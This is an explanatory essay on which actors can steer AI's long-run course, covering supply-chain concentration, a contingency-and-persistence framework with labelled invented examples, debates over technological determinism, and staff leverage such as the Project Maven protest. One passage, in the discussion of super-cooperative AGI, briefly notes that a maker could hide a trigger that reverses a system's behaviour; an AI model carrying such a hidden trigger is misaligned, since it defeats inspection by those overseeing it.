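# Who can steer the long-run development of AI: individuals, mass action, governments, experts and markets

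## What a lever on AI's long-run course is, and how its effect is counted

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) consists largely of models, which are computer programs that gain their abilities through training on enormous amounts of text, images and other data. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models, and only a few companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. AI's long-run course is who builds AI over the coming decades, what kinds they build, in what order and how fast, and who controls it. Many people want to influence that course, but they disagree about whether anyone can and, if so, who.

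A lever is an action, such as a law, a strike, an audit or a liability rule, that could change how AI develops. Several kinds of actor have levers, but *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) finds no single centre of control over frontier AI. Companies build and decide, outside evaluators can examine systems and warn of problems, investors can put a price on risk, and governments can regulate inside their own borders. The paper also recounts that in September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies said publicly that capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone.

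### What frontier models need, and who holds it

Training a frontier model takes chips, capital, electricity, skilled people, data and legal permission. Whoever supplies one of these may have leverage over the companies that need it.

Computing capacity, or compute, is the easiest input to count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five leading developers had at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta 1 million and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI 0.6 million, with wide error margins. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware and rent the rest from cloud providers, some of which also compete with them in developing AI. Five firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute by late 2025,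 up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Suppliers become fewer further up the supply chain. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scored each stage on the index that competition authorities use, which sums the squares of market shares and reaches 10,000 when one supplier has the whole market. United States agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Use of frontier models scores about 1,150 and cloud services 1,410. High-bandwidth memory, which three firms make, scores 4,174. Advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and logic into a working AI chip, scores 8,100 because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does about 90% of it. The machines that print the finest circuits score 10,000 because only the Dutch firm ASML makes them. Some of these shares come from market trackers whose figures change from quarter to quarter, but the ordering is hard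 to dispute.

This kind of control works more by withholding supply than by raising prices. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises unit cost by about θ%. For gallium, a metal used in tiny amounts in chips, θ is close to zero, so even a steep price rise hardly matters, but losing the supply altogether stops production. China makes about 99% of the world's primary gallium. It began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. Control of chips may matter less in future. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that diminishing returns to scale could let actors with little compute reach frontier capability.

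Capital has become a tighter constraint. The big American technology firms are spending about $750 billion on AI in 2026, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). Their earnings cannot cover all of it. In the third quarter Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $9.1 billion more cash than it took in, and it plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). When the results came out in late October, four of the firms lost $900 billion of market value in a day. Lenders and shareholders can refuse to supply the next round of money, or attach conditions to it. The same expense keeps newcomers out. Access to compute yields better models, which bring in customers, whose payments finance more compute. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) identifies this loop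 as a source of cumulative advantage.

The obstacle for electricity is the wait for a grid connection. Akimitsu reports that a new American generator typically waits about five years, up from less than two in 2008. This gives utilities and the authorities that approve new lines a say in who can build data centres, although they seldom use it with AI's long-run development in mind.

The influence of skilled people is harder to measure. Maximilian Kasy, an Oxford economist, lists expertise with data, compute and energy as the inputs whose controllers have too much power over AI, according to Geyiktepe's summary of his Harvard talk. Researchers can resign or refuse a task, but Myers West observes in *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI* that a few firms have spent over a decade shaping the field's career incentives and what counts as prestigious work, so the firms have some influence over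 how employees use their leverage.

Governments can license or forbid AI models, but only within their own borders. Akimitsu counts 164 frontier models released in 2025, using a definition that covers more than the few most advanced. Chinese organisations released 79 of them and American organisations 68, so neither government could have licensed or forbidden even half of the total.

A few of the buyers are large enough to affect the whole field. Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, judge that the biggest AI firms can now set the pace of aggregate investment, the direction of research and the terms on which others get critical inputs. But being able to grant or withhold something isn't enough to steer AI. ASML could halt the production of advanced chips tomorrow but has no evident reason to, and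 a shareholder can sell their shares but changes nothing if another shareholder buys them.

### Speed, direction and control

Some levers change the speed of AI development (how soon a given capability arrives), others change its direction (what companies build first, and with what safeguards), and others change who controls the result. A single act can have a good effect on one of these and a bad effect on another, and a good deal of disagreement about AI policy comes from people judging it by different effects.

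Changing only the speed of progress may matter less than it appears to. The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that the usual case for faster progress depends heavily on how humanity ends. If faster progress also brings that end sooner, the gain can disappear. He suggests either learning more about that connection or favouring some kinds of progress over others, "changing where we are going, rather than just how soon we get there". The same doubt applies to a delay that moves every development back by a year without changing their order. Pacing differs because it slows gains in frontier capability while safety work continues at full speed, and so changes which of the two comes first. Early acts might also matter more than their size suggests because, as Ord argues in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a small push can decide which of several possible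 stable states a society settles into.

Control over AI development can change while its speed and direction stay the same. Suppose a company gives an outside supervisor the authority to halt a training run. Until the supervisor uses that authority, the company releases the same models on the same dates, but someone new can now stop a run. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control requires identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the system while stopping still makes a difference, and who are held accountable if they fail to. Kasy is concerned with an earlier step, who chooses the objective that an AI system pursues. A hiring program that does exactly what its owner asked may still benefit the owner by harming applicants.

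### Leverage as a difference

Leverage is the difference a lever makes to AI's long-run course, compared with what would have happened without it. That comparison is hard to make. If a company cancels a model and a rival releases an equally capable one a month later, the cancellation had almost no leverage, even though it was expensive for the company.

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, breaks such comparisons down into three factors in *What We Owe the Future*, his 2022 book on how present actions affect the distant future. Significance is the average value that a state of affairs adds while it exists. Persistence is how long it lasts once somebody has brought it about. Contingency is the extent to which it would not have come about without that person's action. One of his examples is the glyptodont, a huge armoured mammal that human hunters wiped out some 12,000 years ago. Its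 absence is extremely persistent, since it will last as long as the universe. MacAskill guesses that the absence was not very contingent, because if those hunters had spared the last animals, others would probably have killed them later. *Jane Eyre*, by contrast, was extremely contingent, because nobody else would have written it if Charlotte Brontë had not.

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, turn this into arithmetic. Let V be the total value that some feature of the world contributes, given the act, and T the time for which it exists. Write ΔV and ΔT for the changes that the act makes to each. Then

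significance = ΔV / ΔT, persistence = T, contingency = ΔT / T,

and the product of the three is ΔV, the change in value that the act brought about. In their example a feature would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in four successive periods. Without the act it exists only in the second and third periods; with the act it exists in all four. Persistence is 4, contingency is one half, and significance is 9 divided by 2, or 4.5. Multiplied together they give 9, which is also what one gets by adding the first and last periods directly.

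For AI it helps to separate out a fourth quantity, offset, which is the share of one actor's effect that others cancel by responding, for example when rivals do what one company declined to do. A full account of ΔV would already include those responses, so offset adds nothing to the theory. But it helps distinguish two doubts that people often confuse: that the outcome was coming even if nobody had acted (low contingency), and that the act set off reactions that undid it (high offset).

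Rosenbacke and colleagues clearly think offset is high for a company that pauses alone. They write that such a company might sacrifice years of effort and fall behind its rivals without reducing the danger to anyone, but they assert this without measuring it. Offset can also be negative, when others copy an act and increase its effect. The same paper examines fifty older safeguards, from the football referee to the stock-exchange trading halt, and finds that almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. That is encouraging, but the collection includes only safeguards that caught on, so we cannot tell from it how many rules adopted by one party never spread.

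### An invented testing law

Suppose companies in one country release twelve frontier models a year, and the country passes a law adding three months of safety testing to each. If nobody reacted, the law would add 36 months of testing a year. But suppose a third of the work moves abroad, where the law doesn't apply. Four of the twelve models then avoid the added testing, so the offset is one third and the law adds 24 months a year. Its total effect also depends on how long it lasts and whether it would have passed anyway.

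| Case | Months of testing added per year, after offset | Years in force | Contingency | Total months added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament repeals the law after a year | 24 | 1 | 1 | 24 |
| The law lasts ten years | 24 | 10 | 1 | 240 |
| The law lasts ten years, but an identical one would have passed two years later and ended on the same date | 24 | 10 | 0.2 | 48 |

The three laws look the same on the day of the vote, but the lasting one does ten times as much as the one that parliament repeals. Campaigners who won a law that would have passed later anyway can claim two of its ten years of effect, which is still twice what the repealed law achieved. This assumes that the law would have ended on the same date either way. If the later law would also have run for ten years, passing it early moves the testing forward but doesn't add any.

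The numbers are made up, and multiplying them is a bookkeeping method, not a measured law. MacAskill and colleagues call their version a useful heuristic and don't claim it is the final word. The table counts every month of testing equally, though a month just before AI systems begin building their own more capable successors (recursive self-improvement) could matter more than a year at some other time. It leaves out who controls the models, though the four that moved abroad are now under a different government. It also treats the law's effects as ending when the law is repealed, though companies might well keep a useful test.

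When the factors are uncertain, multiplying their averages can also give the wrong total, because the factors tend to move together. Suppose there is an even chance that foreign governments match the law. If they do, no work moves abroad and the law lasts ten years. If they don't, all the work moves abroad and parliament repeals the law after one year. The first case yields 360 months and the second yields none, so the expected total is 180 months. Using the average offset (one half) and the average duration (5.5 years) would instead give 99 months. MacAskill and colleagues warn against this shortcut.

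### Six views and four questions

The disagreement over who can steer AI predates the events of 2026. Project Syndicate's *Who Controls AI?*, a 2023 collection of commentaries, already contained most of the positions. The historian Harold James was close to the view that technology and competition set AI's course and leave little choice, a view whose strong form is called technological determinism. Some people look instead to individuals inside AI companies, the founders and researchers who decide what to build and can refuse to build it. Believers in mass action look to voters, protesters, workers and customers; the economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and Austin Lentsch treated the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike as a test of what workers could win. Advocates of government regulation hold that only the law can constrain an unwilling company. Anne-Marie Slaughter and Fadi Chehadé argued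 for expert governance, in which scientists, ethicists and other specialists agree on a framework that governments can then adopt. Those who favour market incentives want to make caution profitable through liability, insurance and the demands of investors and buyers.

These camps disagree on four questions, all of them at least partly factual. The first is whether societies have steered powerful technologies before, or whether the outcomes that look like choices would have happened anyway. The second is what made AI companies hold back when they did: conscience, staff, customers, the law or fear of a lawsuit. The third is whether rivals cancel out one actor's restraint, and the fourth is how long a change lasts. Someone who thinks rivals offset nearly all of one actor's restraint will expect little from any lever that binds only one company or country. Someone who thinks most changes fade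 within a few years will care less about who wins the next vote than about what would be hard to undo.

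## The view that technology and competition set the course

The simplest answer to who can steer AI is that nobody can, at least not for long. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend the strong form of this view in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They deny that anyone can really choose between AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already largely fixed the course of civilisation, so humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever people now decide. They compare this course to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but can't stop it from reaching the valley floor.

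### The steps of the argument

The argument starts from the fact that every invention depends on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before people learned to grind lenses, or install electric lighting before they learned to generate electricity. Few people dispute this, but it proves little by itself, because existing knowledge always makes many different inventions possible.

Barnett and colleagues argue that inventions tend to follow soon after they become possible, often by several people working independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately worked out the process for smelting aluminium that the world still uses. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly first ran his jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his in April. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost the same telephone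 on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

Isolated societies also arrived at similar technologies. When Hernán Cortés reached the Americas in 1519, he met a civilisation that had developed separately from his own for more than 10,000 years. Yet the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigated fields, street grids around central plazas, the concept of zero, currency, monarchs, tax-collecting bureaucracies and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which any society facing it will tend to find.

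Barnett and colleagues then argue that attempts to go without a technology fail when it gives whoever adopts it a quick and overwhelming advantage that nothing else can provide. Many countries built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to limit their spread. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. Barnett and colleagues do not count nuclear power as a counterexample because other fuels could replace it, or human cloning because its benefits would take decades to arrive. They accept that people may be able to delay or regulate a decisive technology, but they do not accept that humanity can forgo it.

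On their account, AI is such a technology because machines could in principle do any task. In their example, a vacuum cleaner helps a person clean, but every room still needs a person in it. Robots that work alone remove that limit, since a thousand of them can clean a thousand rooms at once. The same reasoning applies to almost every job, so AI that replaces workers will in the long run outcompete AI that helps them, and a nation that declines to use it will fall far behind.

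This last step treats economic incentives as being as fixed as physics, but laws help create them. The cost of owning an autonomous robot depends on who pays when it injures someone, how the state taxes machines and wages, and whether the law requires a person to be present. A country that adopted such rules alone might well suffer for it, but that is a claim about competition between countries and needs its own evidence. The concession about delay also matters more than Barnett and colleagues allow. Pacing is a delay that changes the order of events, and "roughly the same order" is the part of their thesis they support least.

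### What multiple discovery can show

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas asked whether inventions are inevitable, and listed nearly 150 that two or more people had made independently. Robert Merton, a later sociologist whom Barnett and colleagues quote, called independent multiple discovery "in principle the dominant pattern rather than a subsidiary one". This is strong evidence about individual inventors. Hall and Héroult found their process within the same year, so without Hall the world would probably have had it at most a year later. The process has been in use for about 140 years, so the contingency of Hall's work is less than 1%.

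The evidence is weaker for anything larger than one inventor. Hall and Héroult didn't know of each other, but they could draw on the same published chemistry, and both lived in industrial economies with a use for cheap aluminium. The science and the demand would still have existed without one of them, so their coincidence doesn't show what would have happened if either condition had been missing. Lists of multiple discoveries also include only things that somebody discovered, so they can't show how many possible technologies nobody pursued.

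On timing, Allan Dafoe, who heads frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has a better argument than the list of coincidences. In *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, a set of excerpts from a 2025 interview, he points out that researchers had key ideas about training neural networks long before computers were cheap enough to make those ideas useful. If everyone had missed them, computing would have become so cheap that any doctoral student could have found them by experimenting. A breakthrough therefore can't come before the hardware and is unlikely to come very long after it. The length of this delay matters a great deal for policy, but Dafoe doesn't estimate it. GPT-4's two years are a single case, and they show how long it took when a company was willing to pay for the attempt, not how long it would have taken otherwise.

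Even if each invention can arrive only within a short period, the order of inventions is still partly open. Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, argues in *Technocalvinism* that tools for attacking computers do not in principle have to arrive before tools for defending them. Both depend on the same earlier knowledge, so funders and engineers can decide which to work on first. Deliberately bringing protective technologies forward in this way is called differential technological development.

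Who will control a technology is even less settled in advance. People who think inventions are inevitable often cite the telephone, which was evidently coming in 1876 with or without Bell. But on the morning of the day Bell and Gray filed, it was still undecided who would own the rights to it. The patent office recorded Bell's application as its fifth filing of the day and Gray's as its thirty-ninth, and Bell received the patent. Similarly, several AI companies may be able to build much the same model within months of each other, and it could still matter a good deal which does so first and which government it answers to.

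### Competition as the mechanism

Dafoe's view is more moderate than that of Barnett and colleagues, and it relies more on competition than on discovery. He studied technological determinism as an academic before he worked on AI. An older generation of scholars had written as though technology itself drove society. Lewis Mumford wrote of "the Machine", and Jacques Ellul held that people make choices, but under pressure from the demands of technique. Later historians and sociologists, known as social constructivists, examined particular inventions closely and found people with competing visions behind them. Early on, for example, nobody knew what a bicycle would end up looking like. Dafoe said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that when he began his doctorate at Cornell, his department told him no serious person believed in technological determinism.

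Dafoe thinks both camps were right at their own scale. Close study of decisions can explain why the bicycle has its present form, but not why transport has kept getting faster over the centuries, or why the number of transistors on a chip grew so regularly that engineers could predict it years ahead. He proposes that patterns like these come from a kind of selection, which he has called military-economic adaptationism. Nobody is obliged to use a technology just because it exists, but once one group gains wealth or military strength by using it, other groups must either adopt it too or lose resources to that group. This can happen even if nobody wants the result. Dafoe notes that the health and welfare of the median person probably fell between the agricultural revolution and the industrial one.

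The standard example is Japan, whose rulers had deliberately limited technological development for centuries. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry sailed into Tokyo Bay with steam-powered warships, and the United States forced the country to open to trade. Within 15 years Japan had begun the Meiji Restoration and was rapidly remaking its state and economy.

China faced similar threats from the West, but fundamental economic change came there about three decades later than in Japan. In *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, Haym and Motin look at the beliefs of each country's elite, as well as foreign pressure, to explain why Meiji Japan succeeded in modernising its state while Qing China failed. Competition may harm a society that refuses a technology without determining how soon that society adopts it. Thirty years is a short time in the kind of history Dafoe wants to explain, but it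 is ten times the interval between GPT-3, in 2020, and GPT-4, in 2023.

The pressure to adopt new technology also varies. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that states adopt it partly to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion, and that the structure of the international system affects how hard states compete and therefore how willing their leaders are to speed up adoption. If that is right, an agreement that made rival states feel safer would weaken the pressure on all of them to adopt AI quickly. Barnett and colleagues exclude this possibility because they treat the incentive as constant.

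Dafoe describes other ways technology can constrain people. In technological politics, a group builds its aims into a design. The planners of Paris, for instance, built straight boulevards that made it easier for cavalry to reach rioters. If AI is like that, its designers' influence will outlast them. Technological momentum comes from sunk costs. For example, it is hard to make a city dense again once it has spread out around the car. If AI develops this kind of momentum, early decisions about it will matter more than later ones. Dafoe doubts that this happens often. He suspects that most of the technologies we ended up with won on costs and benefits, so heavy early investment in the alternatives would have changed less than people suppose. The philosopher Langdon Winner feared instead that one invention after another would leave humanity adrift on unintended consequences, directed by neither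 competition nor deliberate choice.

Dafoe draws on all this to advise reformers on where to direct their efforts. He says that a push in one direction may provoke a weaker, equal or stronger push back, so history isn't the sum of everyone's efforts. He would rather give reformers an accurate picture of that resistance than encourage them to believe that everything is possible. In the excerpts from his interview, he says people have had some ability to steer how a technology develops, who develops it, and what they use it for first. His own work aims at this kind of steering and includes tests for dangerous capabilities and research on AI systems that cooperate well.

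Dafoe offers no formula for finding where resistance is weak, but his theory suggests judging it roughly by how far a change would set an actor back against its competitors. A week-long safety check that catches faults customers would have complained about should meet little resistance, while giving up a capability that wins wars should meet a great deal. He also believes that much depends on the ideas and character of a few people at pivotal moments, and he joined DeepMind partly to advise such people. His theory is convenient for him because it supports working at a leading AI company. The views of Barnett and colleagues and of Drago also suit their work, since the Barnett essay ends with an invitation to apply for jobs and Drago's company builds AI meant to serve individual users.

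### Unused inventions and untestable claims

Drago named his essay after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born whether to save or damn them. He thinks the strong form of determinism similarly relieves people of blame for what they choose to build.

Some of his best evidence comes from the same societies that Barnett and colleagues use. Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but built no carts. The Maya carried goods without wheels along limestone roads, one of them more than sixty miles long and almost perfectly straight. The Incas domesticated llamas and loaded cargo on their backs. Elsewhere, Greeks of the second century BC built a geared device for tracking the heavens that nobody matched in complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD, and the recipe for Roman concrete disappeared for nearly two thousand years. Societies also managed large projects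 without the hierarchies that Barnett and colleagues regard as the usual solution. Matthijs Maas, in *No True Scotland*, mentions Silbury Hill, a mound that Neolithic Britons living at subsistence level built at about the same time as the pyramids of Giza and on a similar scale.

These cases seriously weaken the claim that isolated societies converge, but they weaken Dafoe's claim much less. Selection by competition predicts that societies will differ while they are apart and grow alike once they meet, which is roughly what happened in Mexico after 1519. Today's AI developers are not isolated, since they read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and sell to the same customers. The history of the wheel is therefore a poor guide to whether one of them could ignore a method that works for the rest.

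Drago also objects that Barnett and colleagues have made their claim impossible to test. They begin by saying that technologies appear almost as soon as they become possible, and later confine the claim to technologies that offer a decisive advantage. If people decline to develop a technology, a determinist can reply that its advantage wasn't decisive, and if an invention appears centuries late, that it appeared in the end. The objection is partly fair, but Barnett and colleagues do name two conditions that anyone could check in advance: the technology has no good substitute, and it brings benefits quickly. A single technology that met both conditions would refute their claim if every capable country went without it for generations. However, so few technologies meet both conditions that history provides little evidence for either side.

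Drago's other main argument is that people's choices made modern AI arrive sooner. Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when keeping it secret would have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a billion dollars from donors who expected no return. It later released ChatGPT although, according to Drago, most of its staff doubted it would succeed. He concludes that the world is decades closer to general intelligence than it would otherwise have been, and cites expert forecasts, in which the expected wait has shrunk tenfold since 2020. Those forecasts show how much experts have changed their minds, not how much longer AI would have taken if Google had kept its research secret. If Dafoe is right that cheap computing would soon have led somebody else to the same ideas, these choices may have saved a few years rather than decades.

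A single company can speed up a technology, because other companies will copy whatever works, but it can't slow the technology down unless they hold back too. Drago's examples show acceleration, so they offer more encouragement to people who want to build something different than to people who want restraint. Drago belongs mostly to the first group. He wants talented people to build AI that makes workers more productive, and hopes that such tools will get cheaper and better as they sell, as solar panels did. He thinks the opportunity may close, because ordinary people are valuable customers only while they still earn wages. Dafoe's doubts about technological momentum raise the question of whether such an early lead would last, and neither he nor Drago has direct evidence about AI.

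### Whether the past is a guide to coordination

Barnett and colleagues infer a permanent limit on humanity's ability to choose its technologies from the record of failed attempts to forgo them. Those attempts took place in a world of competing states and firms that coordinated badly, so they don't show what a better coordinated world would do. Humanity's capacity to act together can change. People have built scientific bodies, treaties and inspection systems that their ancestors lacked, and they may build better ones. A civilisation able to form an intention and keep to it could choose among possible technologies in a way that no past society could.

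This objection works only if coordination improves soon enough. Some people expect AI itself to help, by making bargains easier to reach and monitor. Dafoe examines an optimistic version of this view, which he calls the super-cooperative AGI hypothesis. It holds that AI systems with roughly the full range of human abilities (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) will become so good at cooperating that they solve the world's collective problems as a by-product. He gives several reasons to doubt it. People can often predict each other because they share a biology and much of a culture, and two democracies can read each other's newspapers, but AI systems might have goals that nobody anticipates. Inspecting a system might not show how it will behave, since its maker could have hidden a trigger in it that reverses its behaviour. Those who cooperate well may also do so at the expense of everyone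 they leave out.

### Adoption at the speed of institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject determinism on different grounds. The two computer scientists compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but which people absorbed through ordinary institutions. In an April 2025 talk at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Narayanan distinguished AI methods from the applications built with them and from the adoption of those applications. Methods can improve quickly, but adoption is slow because a hospital or a court has to change its procedures, retrain its staff and satisfy its regulators before a new tool makes much difference. If most of AI's effects have to pass through such institutions, the institutions have considerable influence over them.

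The available figures fit this picture, at least for AI's first years in general use. In slides that the World Bank has posted, Narayanan reports that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, and that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of the range imply a gain of about 25% for each hour worked with AI. The total gain was therefore modest because people used the tools so little, and it could grow quickly if they used them for more of the day.

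According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Narayanan and Kapoor think that laws against the catastrophic risks of general AI would be premature, because lawmakers would aim at the wrong targets. They compare the attempt to planning for an industrial society at the dawn of the Industrial Revolution. So they think institutions have plenty of power to steer AI, but expect people to use it gradually as problems appear. Their essay, as its publisher the Knight First Amendment Institute presents it, sets out a worldview and doesn't try to answer every counter-argument. It also rules out a "fast takeoff", a sudden leap in AI's abilities, and the case for waiting depends on that.

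One critical reply, *AI is not normal technology*, grants that adoption is slow where safety is at stake and that benchmarks can mislead, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor still understate how far AI could change human life. Slow adoption is also limited as a way of steering AI, because it gives influence to organisations that take AI in from outside, such as schools and hospitals. An AI company is adopting AI too when it uses its own models to write code and run experiments, and it doesn't need those organisations' consent. The people who run the company and work there therefore decide how fast to adopt AI for recursive self-improvement.

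## The case for individuals and staff inside AI companies

If the people inside an AI company decide how fast it automates its own research, a few thousand employees may have more say over AI's long-run course than most governments. The case for relying on them starts with their scarcity. Drago argues that money alone can't buy progress in AI, because few people can advance the frontier. He notes that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, and the researcher accepted only after Meta reportedly added another half a billion. The offer suggests Meta believed its next choice was much worse, but Meta could have been wrong, and it may have been paying partly to keep him away from its rivals.

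Decisions are also concentrated in a few people. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so its other shareholders can't overrule him. At other companies, a handful of founders and senior researchers decide what to train and when to release it. On this view, persuading one such person could achieve as much as passing a law, and sooner.

### What one employee can do

The least dramatic route is choosing where to work. This can change which company leads, though not the number of researchers in the field. In remarks quoted by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that rivals adopted some of its safety practices after recruits cited them. Founding a company gives a person far more control. Amodei and other former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021, hoping to show that responsible practices were possible at the frontier. But a new company is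 also a new competitor, and thezvi objects that Anthropic draws other companies into a race for capability as well as for better standards.

Employees who stay in their jobs can refuse particular tasks. In 2018 nine Google engineers declined to build a security feature that the company needed for sensitive military contracts, and Google postponed it, Bloomberg reported at the time. Speaking out works less directly, by informing people with other kinds of influence, such as legislators and journalists. Resigning withdraws a person's labour and can make what they say more believable, because they have made a sacrifice. Signing a statement with colleagues is a smaller sacrifice for each person, and it lets every employee see how many others share their worry.

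### Leaders and scientists who died in mid-career

It is hard to tell whether a powerful person changes events or just holds office while they happen. A country may replace its leader because the economy is failing, for example, so a recovery under the next leader proves little. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of such deaths is unrelated to the economy. Their data covered 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000 and included 57 usable deaths. They compared each country's average growth in the five years before the death with the average in the five years after.

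If leaders made no difference, growth should shift across these deaths only as much as it does at other times. In fact the variance of the shifts was 31% higher. Writing J for the ratio of the actual variance to the expected one, their model implies

J = 1 + θ²T(1 − ρ) / σ²

where θ is the change in annual growth that comes from a leader one standard deviation better, T is the five-year window, σ is the ordinary yearly variation in growth (about 6 percentage points) and ρ is the correlation between the quality of a leader and that of the successor. With J at 1.31 and ρ at zero, θ comes to about 1.5 percentage points a year, which is a very large effect for one person to have on an economy.

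The term (1 − ρ) matters for anyone thinking of leaving a job. If successors are identical to the people they replace, ρ is 1 and the death changes nothing, however powerful the office. The method therefore measures how much it matters that one person holds the job rather than their successor.

The effect appeared only in autocracies, where θ was about 2.1 percentage points, and was strongest under autocrats who faced no legislature or political parties. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect on growth. Across all the deaths, growth didn't change on average, so we can't tell from this result which leaders are good, only that leaders matter. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated the contributions of individual leaders and found that few were statistically significant.

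*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) applied a similar method to researchers. It compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which 452 eminent life scientists had worked before dying mid-career with similar subfields whose stars had lived. After a death, the star's former collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the subfield, while scientists who had never worked with the star published about 9% more. Total output rose by about 5%, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from no change. The outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their additional papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. They seem to have stayed away earlier mostly because they were reluctant to challenge the star, and less because stars controlled funding or journals.

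The study of scientists is more relevant to AI because it measures what happened to a whole field. Jones and Olken measured each country's own growth, and when a bad leader holds back one economy, its neighbours don't automatically make up the loss. When a star scientist died, other researchers made up roughly all of the lost output, but the direction of the research changed. If AI works the same way, one researcher's departure would do little to slow the field but might still affect which ideas it pursues.

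Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields where research needs so much capital that a few large teams do all of it, and frontier AI is such a field. An outsider with a new idea in AI can't easily get a hundred thousand chips, whereas one in biology can apply for a grant. A star's influence at an AI company may therefore be harder for others to replace. The finding about autocrats suggests, by analogy, that the head of a company will matter most where no board or outside regulator can restrain them. The analogy is limited because a company that grows too slowly can lose its investors and staff within five years, a risk countries don't usually face.

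### When the company hires someone else

One objection to refusing or resigning is that the company will hire someone else. The worker's decision then changes the company's output only by the difference between that worker and the next-best hire, plus whatever the company loses while the post is empty.

Suppose a team has ten researchers who each do 100 units of useful work a year, and that the best available applicant would do 95, the next 90, and so on. If one researcher quits, the company loses 5 units a year once it has hired a replacement. If the post stays empty for three months, the company loses 25 units in that time, so in the first year the vacancy matters more than the difference in skill. But if several researchers leave together, the company has to hire weaker applicants too.

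| Researchers who leave together | Units lost per year after hiring | Loss per person who left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 75 | 15 |
| 10 | 275 | 27.5 |

If ten people left one by one over several years, and equally good new applicants appeared each time, the company would lose only 50 units a year in total. Leaving together would make each of them more than five times as effective. The invented numbers also leave out departing staff's knowledge of how the company's systems work, nearly all of which a group would take with it. But if the leavers join a rival, the field as a whole may lose nothing.

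Resigning can also backfire if the replacement is less cautious. Suppose each of five people on a team has an independent 20% chance of raising the alarm about a dangerous training run. The chance that at least one of them does is 67%. If one resigns and the company hires someone with only a 5% chance, it falls to 61%. If all five are replaced by such people, it falls to 23%. A group of cautious researchers who walk out may therefore slow their company while making it more reckless, unless the walkout changes company policy. This is the best argument for staying, although people who want to keep a well-paid job also have a self-interested reason to accept it.

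Staff may lose this leverage as AI improves. A company no longer needs employees' consent for tasks its own models can do, so threatening to leave is likely to be more effective before a company automates its research than after.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a United States Department of Defense programme that used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive to end the work, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract. A few days later it published AI principles that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons.

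Staff protests probably stopped Google from renewing its Maven contract, but they had much less effect on the Pentagon, which continued Maven with other suppliers. By 2025 Palantir, a data-analysis company, had a Maven contract worth up to about $1.3 billion. Google also dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion military cloud contract in October 2018, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its new principles, and the Pentagon chose Microsoft.

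The pledge lasted six years and eight months, a long time for a promise that management could delete whenever it liked. But Google removed it in February 2025, just as AI was becoming useful enough for armies to want it badly. Two senior executives wrote at the time that democracies should win the global competition for AI leadership.

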